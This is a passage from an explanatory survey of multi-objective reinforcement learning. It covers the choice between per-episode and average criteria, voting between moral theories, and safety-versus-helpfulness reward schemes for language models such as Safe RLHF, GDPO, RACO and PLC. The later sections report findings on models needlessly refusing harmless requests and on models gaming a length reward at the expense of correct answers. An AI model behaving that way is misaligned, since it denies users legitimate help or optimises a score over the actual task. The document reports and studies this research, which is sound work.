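SER causes a different problem for algorithms that choose each action by its Q-values, even though it looks simpler than ESR. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* studies this problem in Space Traders, a small task that Vamplew and colleagues had used earlier to identify it. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and the agent chooses one of three methods for each leg. If a leg fails, the episode ends.

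| Method | A to B: chance of success, average time | B to A: chance of success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The agent should complete at least 88% of its missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. Of the nine plans without random choices, the best is to fly out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

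An agent that compares Q-values at planet B won't find this plan. At B, it chooses the direct route home because that route succeeds 90% of the time, which passes the threshold, and is faster than the indirect route. Given that choice, only the indirect route out from planet A keeps the overall success rate above 88%, so the agent takes the slow route first and the fast one second. This also succeeds 90% of the time, but it takes 19.9 units.

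The right choice at B depends on what fraction of missions fail before reaching it. If a tenth fail on the way out, the agent can't risk any of the rest on the way back. A running total of the current episode's rewards doesn't contain that failure rate. This difficulty doesn't arise under ESR, because the agent never has to make one episode compensate for another.

The paper tests several repairs, including redesigned rewards and statistics collected across episodes, and finds that they have limitations. Noise in the Q-values, which TLO handles badly, makes the problem worse. If random choices are acceptable, an agent can do even better by teleporting out and returning indirectly on 80% of missions, and flying indirectly both ways on the rest. It then succeeds exactly 88% of the time and averages 11.2 units of time per mission.

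### Utility functions with no best policy

Some utility functions have no best policy. In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024) prove that, under SER, a best policy exists for every starting state if the problem is finite and the utility function is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. The policy needs no memory, though it may need to make random choices.

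A jump in the utility function can break the guarantee. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, the agent chooses once between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility is *x*/2 + *y*, plus a bonus of 1 if *x* is above zero, where *x* and *y* are the average rewards. If the agent takes the first option with probability *p* > 0, the utility is 2 − *p*/2, which rises as *p* shrinks. But at *p* = 0 the agent loses the bonus and the utility drops to 1, so no value of *p* is optimal.

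ESR has its own version of the problem. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent in an endless task can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1000) at each step, and the utility is high only if both totals are above zero. The first reward is like a small duty and the second like profitable work. With a discount factor of 0.1, doing the duty at the first step and working from then on scores 112. Waiting until the second step to do the duty scores 1,011, and waiting until the third scores 1,101. The agent does better each time it delays the duty by another step, but it must do the duty eventually, so no policy is best. A deadline would solve this. More generally, a best ESR policy always exists if the problem is finite and episodes have a maximum length, because the agent then has only finitely many plans to compare.

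Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also show that the best policy from the start of an episode may not look best from a later state, even with a smooth utility function. They call such policies contradictory and want algorithms to check for them. The two-step example with *x*² + *y*² is one case, since (4, 4) is the right choice only for an agent that has already earned (1, 0). If the designer wants to judge whole episodes, though, the agent is right to keep to its original plan. The policy seems contradictory only because scoring from the later state leaves out the reward already earned.

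### When averages are the right target

Averages are the right target when a good episode makes up for a bad one. For constraints such as limits on power and bandwidth, Singh and colleagues recommend a simpler method based on averages. Similarly, a company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about its average electricity use, not the electricity used for each video.

A designer who chooses ESR also has to decide what counts as an episode. If Craftax episodes were half as long, a limit of one violation per episode would allow twice as many violations in the same playing time.

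Some problems need limits over more than one period. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, imagine three workers who share three toxic jobs for a 30-day month. More skilled workers receive smaller doses. These are the daily doses, leaving out some random variation:

| Worker | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 28 | 10 | 4 |
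| Least skilled | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The limits are about 25 a day and 400 a month. If the most skilled worker always does the worst job and the least skilled always does the mildest, everyone stays below the daily limit, but the most skilled worker receives 525 over the month. Rotating the jobs lowers that total but puts somebody else above the daily limit.

Mertens and colleagues trained agents to draw up the schedule. An agent that applied the utility function to each day's doses kept the workers in the jobs that suited their skills. An agent trained for ESR, with a month as the episode, rotated the jobs and kept everyone's total near 400, though some daily doses were too high. An agent trained for SER protected the two more skilled workers and gave the least skilled the worst job much of the time. An agent trained on all three criteria at once favored the two more skilled workers even more.

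They conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The arithmetic supports this, because no rotation keeps all three workers within 400 a month. Even the best rotation leaves the most skilled worker at about 412 when the other two are at the limit.

We can learn less from the results about the difference between SER and ESR. The monthly utility function gives each worker a score that falls from 1 to 0 around a dose of 400, then adds the three scores. With everyone near 400, the total is about 1.5. Giving the least skilled worker the worst job every day scores almost 2 under both criteria, so the agent trained for ESR hadn't found the best policy under ESR. The unfairness comes from adding the workers' scores, and judging each month separately doesn't prevent it.

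## Deciding whose priorities set the trade-off

In the scheduling problem, the utility function favoured giving the least skilled worker the worst job, which that worker would probably not have chosen. A designer who doesn't want to set the trade-off alone can let people choose between finished policies or learn their priorities from their answers to questions. The designer can also divide influence between moral theories or make the agent follow explicit reasons.

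### Choosing from a set of policies

If the agent learns several policies along the Pareto front, people can compare the policies' results instead of comparing weights. In Doors, a building manager who knows whether these are fire doors can decide if saving two moves justifies leaving them open.

People can also change their choice later. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues point out in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* that values can shift quickly in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. An operator with a stored set of policies can then switch to another one. Harland and colleagues' apologising agent switches automatically when a user reacts badly. But anyone who can switch policies can also pick the least safe one on the front, so the designer may want to remove some policies first.

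The computation needed rises steeply with the number of objectives. If a designer tries every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Ten is a realistic number because the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which Vamplew and colleagues use as an example, has ten values. Many combinations lead to the same policy, but identifying them still takes computation.

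The front also rules out fewer policies as the number of objectives grows. If 100 policies had independent random scores, about five would be on the front with two objectives. With ten, more than 90 would be, and people would have to choose from nearly all the policies.

When many people share one agent, they also have to agree on a policy. They could vote, which takes time and has the usual problems of voting systems. Alternatively, the designer can give each person a utility function and combine the results with a rule that protects those who do worst. Suppose three residents of a building rate two policies for a shared robot:

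| Policy | Residents' utilities | Sum | Generalised Gini | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives lower ones more weight (here 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6). Policy B scores higher than A under both this function and the geometric mean, although A has the higher sum. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that a resident gains nothing by multiplying all their ratings by ten, since both policies' scores rise by the same factor. However, a resident can effectively veto a policy by rating it 0, since its score then falls to 0.

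### Learning the weights from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to state a weight. Mannion and colleagues describe a study that used such choices to model experts' preferences among 11 objectives for traffic regulation.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines comparisons with demonstrations. Experts who follow different norms first give demonstrations, and the algorithm learns a separate reward function from each expert. The agent then trains on a weighted sum of these rewards while the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights. From time to time, a person compares two examples of the agent's behaviour, and the algorithm shifts the distribution towards weights that would explain the answer.

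A single answer can be informative. Suppose one example scores 3 on the task and 1 on helping people, and another scores 1 and 2. If *w* is the weight on the task and 1 − *w* the weight on helping, the first example is better when 3*w* + (1 − *w*) > *w* + 2(1 − *w*), or *w* > 1/3. If a person prefers the first example, every weight below 1/3 becomes less likely. The algorithm picks pairs that should narrow the range of likely weights as much as possible.

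Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two gridworlds. In *Emergency*, the agent has its own job to do but can also help people who are lost. In *Delivery*, it delivers packages and can stop to help people or clean the street, and it should avoid breaking vases. With 25 comparisons, the agents learned policies close to the balance implied by the answers. In *Delivery*, they came closer than agents trained on a single reward learned from 1,000 comparisons. Those agents had no demonstrations to learn from, however, so the difference in the number of comparisons alone overstates *MORAL*'s advantage.

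The demonstrations also limit what the answers can change. All the experts avoided vases, so none of the learned rewards favoured breaking them, and malicious answers could do little to encourage it. Honest answers are limited too, because no choice of weights can add a norm that all the experts overlook. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' objection that behaviour may reveal habits rather than ethics also applies here. In the experiments, a program answered all the comparisons according to a fixed target, so the results don't show how the method copes with people who are undecided or disagree.

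### Learning the priorities of a society

Averaging people's priorities can produce priorities that nobody holds. If half of the people put 90% of the weight on safety and the other half put 10%, the average is 50%. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for groups of people with similar priorities and trains a policy for each group.

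They assume that people mostly agree on what each value means and disagree only about its importance. Each person therefore answers two kinds of question about a pair of examples: which one is better on a particular value, such as safety, and which one is better overall. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices.
2. Adjust the groups' weights and the shared reward functions to fit everyone's answers better.
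3. Train the agent on the new rewards, and ask people about its latest behaviour.

The main test simulated 15 firefighters who had to put out a fire and rescue people. They balanced professionalism (following best practice) against saving lives no matter what. The second test used the self-driving car grid from the work on ranked values, with 28 simulated people who weighed achievement, safety and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared their method with one that skips the third step's questions, and with an existing method that spreads weights evenly and then assigns people to them. The utility loss is the largest drop in utility, across all weightings of the values, from using the learned policies instead of the best known ones.

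| Method | Firefighters: choices predicted | Firefighters: utility loss | Car: choices predicted | Car: utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |
| Without questions about new behaviour | 91.5% | 46.65 | 77.1% | 18.56 |
| Evenly spread weights | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |

In the firefighter test (second row), the learned rewards predicted more than nine choices in ten, yet the agents trained on them were useless. The rewards fitted the examples people had already judged but were a poor guide to new behaviour.

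The firefighters had five different sets of priorities. The new method found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. Only about 47% of the groups' weights produced a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, though most of the others came close.

Separate policies suit personal assistants, because each user can have the one for their group. They don't help with a car that drives past pedestrians from every group, because someone still has to choose a single policy for the car. The method also assumes that each person trades one value for another at a fixed rate, and it has not been tested with real people on multi-step problems.

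### Dividing influence among moral theories

Sometimes people disagree about which moral theory is right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is right. The obvious way to combine the rewards is to multiply each one by its theory's credence and add the results.

They explain the problem with trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent acts. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley onto a track with two people, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than diverting. With *X* = 5, the rewards are:

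| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With a credence of 50% in each theory, diverting scores highest at −1.5, against −2.5 for each alternative. But the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of deontology's rewards by ten doesn't change how it ranks the actions, yet doing nothing then scores highest. Multiplying utilitarianism's rewards by ten instead makes pushing score highest. Whoever chooses the units can therefore determine which of the three actions is selected.

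Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence. Their first solution, Nash voting, trains a separate agent to vote on behalf of each theory. Each agent has the same budget per episode to spend on votes for or against actions, and the system multiplies its votes by its theory's credence.

Voters trained to win vote strategically. When an episode contains only one decision, each voter uses its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins even if far more is at stake for the other. The agent also almost never diverts the trolley, because neither theory ranks that option first. Both problems are less severe when the voters have less information. They save some of their budget when a second dilemma with unknown stakes is coming, and they sometimes compromise after training against unknown opponents.

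The second solution, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from each theory's Q-values. For each theory, the system subtracts the average over the available actions, then divides by σ, a measure of how widely the theory's values typically vary:

vote for action *a* = credence × (*Q*(*a*) − average *Q*) / σ

The system adds up the votes, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Changing a theory's units changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the vote stays the same. If the agent faced only the choice in the table, it would divert the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism was between 25% and 75%. In the gridworlds, where *X* varied, σ was an average over many situations, so a theory's vote was stronger when more was at stake under that theory.

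But variance voting is sensitive to options that no theory favors. Suppose the agent has two options. It can do nothing and let the trolley hit five people, or it can divert the trolley onto a track with one person. Both theories score diverting at −1, and the agent diverts if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Now suppose there is also a button that causes a catastrophe, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Both theories rank the button last, but it increases the variance of utilitarianism's scores so much that, after normalization, the difference between one victim and five almost disappears. The agent now diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 89%.

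A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how far anyone can repair this. It says that no voting rule without random choices can have all three of these properties:

- **No dictator.** The result doesn't always follow one predetermined theory.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every theory prefers A to B, the rule doesn't choose B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Adding another option doesn't make the rule switch from A to B.

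Variance voting satisfies the second property but violates the third. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies the third and violates the second, but they have no proof. Removing the catastrophe button would fix this example, but they see no obvious way to extend that fix to harder cases.

Once σ settles, variance voting is a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its σ, so it can't select compromises inside the convex hull. It also leaves open who sets the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey, but these measure different things. A survey in which 60% of people favour utilitarianism measures its popularity, which may be a good reason to give the theory influence even if the designer thinks it is false.

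### Letting explicit reasons decide

An agent can also work out its duties from the facts of a situation, without scoring them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) builds such an agent on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) had proposed the agent's central component, a filter that uses reasons to remove impermissible actions.

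In the main example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may bump into people on the bridge and knock them into the water, where they will drown unless it rescues them. The robot uses two default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them:

- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The agent may also have a ranking of the rules for when it can't follow both. After working out which duty applies, it hands control to a suitable component. A filter can enforce the ban on pushing by blocking individual actions, but a rescue takes many steps and needs a policy trained for rescues.

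The agent learns its rules from a moral judge, which could be a group of people affected by the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds that rule. The agent learns which rules take priority in the same way, from the judge's feedback when rules conflict. In Dargasz's first tests, a program acted as the judge, and the agent learned the reasons and acted on them.

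People can challenge a decision more easily when it rests on a stated reason than when it rests on a weight of 0.7. But a fixed priority ignores how many people are affected and how likely each outcome is. An agent that ranks rescue first would push someone off a bridge to reach a drowning person, even if three people were in the way and the rescue would probably fail. The judge could add exceptions, but enough exceptions about numbers and odds would start to resemble a utility function. Dargasz acknowledges that the approach neglects consequences and suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities.

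### Whether values have an exchange rate

Supporters of weights can argue that every choice implies an exchange rate. The hospital robot's back corridor causes 0.1 more collisions per 1,000 trips than the service tunnel and saves 18 minutes per trip. A manager who chooses the corridor therefore accepts one extra collision for 3,000 hours saved, and by rejecting the main hall, refuses to accept one for about five hours saved. A weighted sum with any rate between those two would lead to the same choices.

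However, the range is so wide that the manager may have no particular rate in mind. Philosophers who think that some values can't be compared have a test for this. Suppose someone can't say whether a robot that protects patients' health is better than one that protects their autonomy. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. Often the person still can't decide, which suggests that the options weren't equal. No utility function can represent this inability to rank the options, but a Pareto front can, since it leaves both available.

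Refusing to trade two values is different from being unable to compare them. A robot that must never steal, however much time stealing would save, can still rank every option because it gives strict priority to not stealing, with no rate of exchange between theft and time. Mannion and colleagues call requirements such as privacy, fairness and transparency "incommensurable", then suggest combining them with a utility function, typically a weighted sum. This is consistent only if they mean that the requirements have no natural common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman design their voting systems for ethical theories with no common scale, but they also consider that a scale may exist and be hard to find, and that experts' judgements could reveal it.

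Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, treat trade-offs and absolute limits as two results of the same learning process. In their model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. People then reward one of the two actions. The copies that took it multiply, and the others disappear. If people reward the task 80% of the time and a share *f* of the copies chooses it, the population's long-run growth depends on

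0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f*, the share of copies that choose the task, is 0.8. If every copy chose the task, the population would disappear the first time people rewarded the rule. But in situations where people never reward the task, the best share is 0, which amounts to an absolute limit on choosing it. An agent that counts past rewards in each situation can learn both the mixed split and the absolute limit.

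Fixed weights can fail to reproduce people's priorities. In a simulation with 144 situations, Brennan and colleagues gave an agent the best possible fixed weights. When the rule's stakes were 2.5 and the task's stakes exceeded 3.4, the agent usually broke a rule that people never waived. Higher stakes don't change the choices of an agent that counts rewards, but later training can. After 100 experiences in which people rewarded following the rule, another 100 in which an automated test rewarded only the task reversed this agent's usual choice. It was likely to break the rule for the first time within the first 12 of those later experiences.

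A built-in ban prevents this, but it can be wrong. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population with the ban survives an average of only 20 encounters.

The 80% result comes from how the model selects copies and isn't an argument for fairness. If each copy faced a separate judgement, always choosing the task would be best. If a fifth of users object to an assistant sharing their documents, sharing 80% of everyone's documents at random would be a poor way to respect those users.

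Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't settle whose preferences should guide an AI system, because the reward frequencies reflect whoever does the rewarding. The other methods also depend on who is chosen to give the demonstrations, answer the survey or act as the moral judge. More data doesn't remove the problem. Mannion and colleagues cite the Moral Machine study, which collected tens of millions of choices about accidents involving self-driving cars and built models of the voters' collective preferences. Such a model can predict what those voters would choose, but it is a political question whether their majority should bind a pedestrian who never took part.

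## Separate safety and helpfulness rewards for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt and the text so far are the state, the next token is the action, and the finished answer usually earns a single reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the language model drifts too far from its original behaviour.

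Developers want answers to be helpful, meaning that they do what the user asked, and harmless. These aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. A model that refuses every request is harmless, but it doesn't help users with safe requests either.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from safety starting with data collection. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

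Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Scores from a model trained only on comparisons have no natural zero, so Wang and colleagues needed reference answers. The safety labels give the cost model its zero, because training pushes its score above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of this kind, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, so a high helpfulness score is a poor guide to whether an answer is safe.

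Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty during training. With a limit on the average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero.

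Training started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran for three rounds. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model as more helpful than the original. These improvements should be attributed to the whole procedure, because each round included new annotations, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

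Dai and colleagues tested the adjustable penalty more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should reach the same average reward and cost as a constraint, so Safe RLHF probably did better because that weight is hard to find. The best weight may have been between 2 and 5, a range they didn't test.

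*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change different parts of this design. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem of safe answers offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, adjusts the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

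### Adding rules to the safety reward

Developers can also calculate part of the safety reward from written rules and add it to a reward learned from people's preferences. For example, the rules could reward refusing to help with a crime and penalize lecturing the user. Changing a rule is quicker than collecting new preference comparisons, but the combined reward depends on the scales of the two scores, as with any weighted sum.

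A rule can avoid this problem by deciding which scores count. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use a reward model that gives separate scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. Their rule depends on the type of prompt:

- **Harmful prompt:** the reward is the safety score alone.
- **Harmless prompt:** the reward is the safety score or the average of all three scores, whichever is lower.

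Suppose a model refuses a harmless request and scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. Its reward is the average, 0.6. A good answer that scores 0.9 on all three earns 0.9. If safety alone counted, the refusal would earn the higher reward. In a test with the model Qwen3-8B, removing this averaging rule from the full training method raised the share of harmless questions refused from 1.2% to 7.8%.

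The rule requires someone to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless, which isn't always possible. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give the example of a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. An attacker could send the same request. The best response may be to ask whether the user has authorisation, but a reward that scores only a single answer may treat that question as unhelpful. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts they wrote with such conflicts or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses met their standard. The prompts were synthetic and the standard was their own, so the figure doesn't show how often models mishandle such requests in ordinary use.

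### When different rewards look the same

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and compute the advantage from the total.

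Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can hide important differences. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt, and each can earn 1 point for safety and 1 for helpfulness. The first answer earns neither point.

| What the second answer earns | Totals | Advantages from the total | Advantages from each reward, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
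| Both points | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Dividing the total by its standard deviation removes the difference between the two rows, so training gives no extra weight to an answer that is both safe and helpful. GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results, which preserves the difference. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so they don't grow as developers add rewards.

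Like variance voting, GDPO gives the same result whatever units each reward uses. But because it rescales each reward within a single group of answers, a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one. Suppose one answer scores 0.51 for helpfulness and −5 for safety, and another scores 0.50 and 0. Adding the rewards before rescaling gives the safer answer an advantage of +0.71. Under GDPO, the helpfulness and safety advantages cancel, so both answers get 0. A larger weight on safety would fix this case, but then a trivial difference in safety could outweigh a large one in helpfulness.

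Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, but not on harmlessness. In one mathematics test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems correctly while keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of problems from the AIME competition, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO reduced the overlong answers to 2.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.2%. GDPO reduced them to 0.2% and lowered accuracy less, to 53.1%.

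The same experiments show that adjusting weights can fail when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. With both algorithms, the model quickly learned to write short answers at the expense of correct ones. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With that change, GDPO's accuracy rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were too long. Refusing is likewise easier than giving a good answer, so a lower weight on safety may not stop a model from refusing too often. The rule for harmless prompts addresses this by withholding the full safety reward from useless refusals.

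Later comparisons have been less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared it with GRPO on programming tasks, using models of four sizes. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their method, CorrGRPO, scored highest at every size. It keeps the total reward but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, so that a reward with a large scale doesn't dominate that number.

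Strangely, CorrGRPO gives both rows in the table the same advantages, −0.5 and +0.5. Only one reward varies in the first row. In the second, the gap between the totals is twice as large, but the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the divisor also doubles. If CorrGRPO can beat GDPO without distinguishing the two rows, the distinction may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest, at least for programming.

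Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured an average safety error rate of 16.10% for GDPO and 15.52% for GRPO with Qwen3-8B. This average combines harmful answers on three tests with needless refusals on a fourth. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses GDPO for a related task, training a model to judge the safety of AI agents. A program checks whether the judge has correctly identified the type of failure, the real-world harm and the source of the risk. The rewards for these have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively.

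### Optimising preferences without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers by minimising

−ln σ(β × [ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the answer people preferred, *y*⁻ is the other answer, π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the comparisons. Training with this formula tends to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The data already contains the answers, so the model doesn't have to write new ones during training.

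Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness produce two such losses, which can pull the model in opposite directions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for this problem called RACO. The paper also gives an example from text summaries, where people want both quality and brevity, but the better summary was the longer one in 60% of the paper's 92,858 pairs.

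Each loss has a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to improve that objective fastest. The simplest approach takes a weighted sum of the gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with these directions of improvement:

- helpfulness: (1, 0)
- harmlessness: (−0.5, 1).

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted step is (0.7, 0.2). Its effect on harmlessness is proportional to 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.15, so the step makes the model more harmful.

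RACO adds a correction that favours the objective doing worst. The correction's length is a fixed fraction *c* of the weighted step's length. If *c* is 0.4, the corrected step is about (0.57, 0.46). Its effect on harmlessness is now +0.18, and its effect on helpfulness falls from +0.70 to +0.57.

This correction can override the weights that the developer chose, so RACO limits each objective's share of the correction to its weight. For example, if the correction would use 0.3 of the helpfulness gradient and 0.7 of the harmlessness gradient, and harmlessness has a weight of 0.2, RACO cuts the 0.7 to 0.2. It then restores the correction to its full length. The limit has no effect when the whole correction comes from one objective, as in the two-parameter example, because restoring the length undoes the cut.

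Chen, Li and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the weighted loss, where a small change in the parameters no longer improves the weighted sum. RACO therefore doesn't add compromises beyond those available with the weighted loss, so any advantage must come from learning faster or converging to a better stationary point.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness with four models of about 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared its answers with those of two other methods that use no reward model, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With equal weights, it won five of eight, with win rates from 47% to 71%. With a harmlessness weight of 0.8, it lost both comparisons for one of the Gemma models, with win rates of 46% and 48%. They explain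 that the other methods were slightly more harmless at that setting but much less helpful.

The win rates fit fractions of 166, which suggests that each comes from about 166 judgements. With so few, any result between 42% and 58% could be due to chance. By that standard, about half of the comparisons are clear wins for RACO and none is a clear loss. The developer also has to tune *c*, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 for different models.

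### Letting one gain cancel another loss

In *Beyond Compromise* (April 2026), Tan, Li and colleagues proposed a more permissive method called Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC). They argue that methods that avoid every loss can get stuck at a mediocre compromise, even when accepting a temporary loss on one objective would lead to larger gains on the others.

PLC calculates a separate advantage for each objective. When an answer does worse than expected on one objective, PLC checks whether it does better than expected on the rest, and multiplies the penalty by

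mask = 2 / (1 + e^(*S*/τ))

where *S* is the weighted gain on the other objectives and τ sets how sharply the mask responds. If *S* is 0, the mask is 1 and the full penalty applies. As *S* grows, the mask approaches 0 and the penalty disappears. If *S* is negative, PLC leaves the penalty unchanged.

For safety, PLC's mask has the opposite effect to a priority rule. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a weight of 0.5 each, and an answer has an advantage of +0.5 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness. A weighted sum gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the answer becomes less likely. With τ = 0.05, PLC's mask is about 0.0001, which nearly removes the harmlessness penalty. The total is then about +0.25, so the harmful answer becomes more likely.

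The size of the harm barely matters, because the mask depends only on the gain in helpfulness. If the harmlessness advantage were −20, the total would still be about +0.25. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.9 also leaves the total positive, because with only two objectives the weight cancels out of the formula for *S* and the mask stays the same. The same applies to safe but unhelpful answers. With such a sharp mask, training clearly discourages an answer only if it does worse than expected on both objectives.

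Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency fades as training converges, assuming gains on the other objectives run out. They acknowledge that the leniency could last much longer when outcomes are highly random.

The measured results are better than this example suggests. Tan and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, giving both objectives equal weight. They scored its answers with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and with the reward models used in training.

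| Method | DeepSeek: helpful | DeepSeek: harmless | Reward model: helpful | Reward model: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| GAPO: seeks steps that improve every objective | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| RiC: puts the desired rewards in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| RS: averages separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |

PLC scored highest in every column. But a model trained on one reward alone, apparently harmlessness, scored 1.12 on the harmlessness reward model, far above PLC's 0.18. The paper labels this model as the one trained for helpfulness, but its low helpfulness score suggests the labels are swapped. DeepSeek gave the same model only 8.71 for harmlessness, lower than PLC's score. The two measures therefore give different estimates of how much harmlessness PLC gives up.

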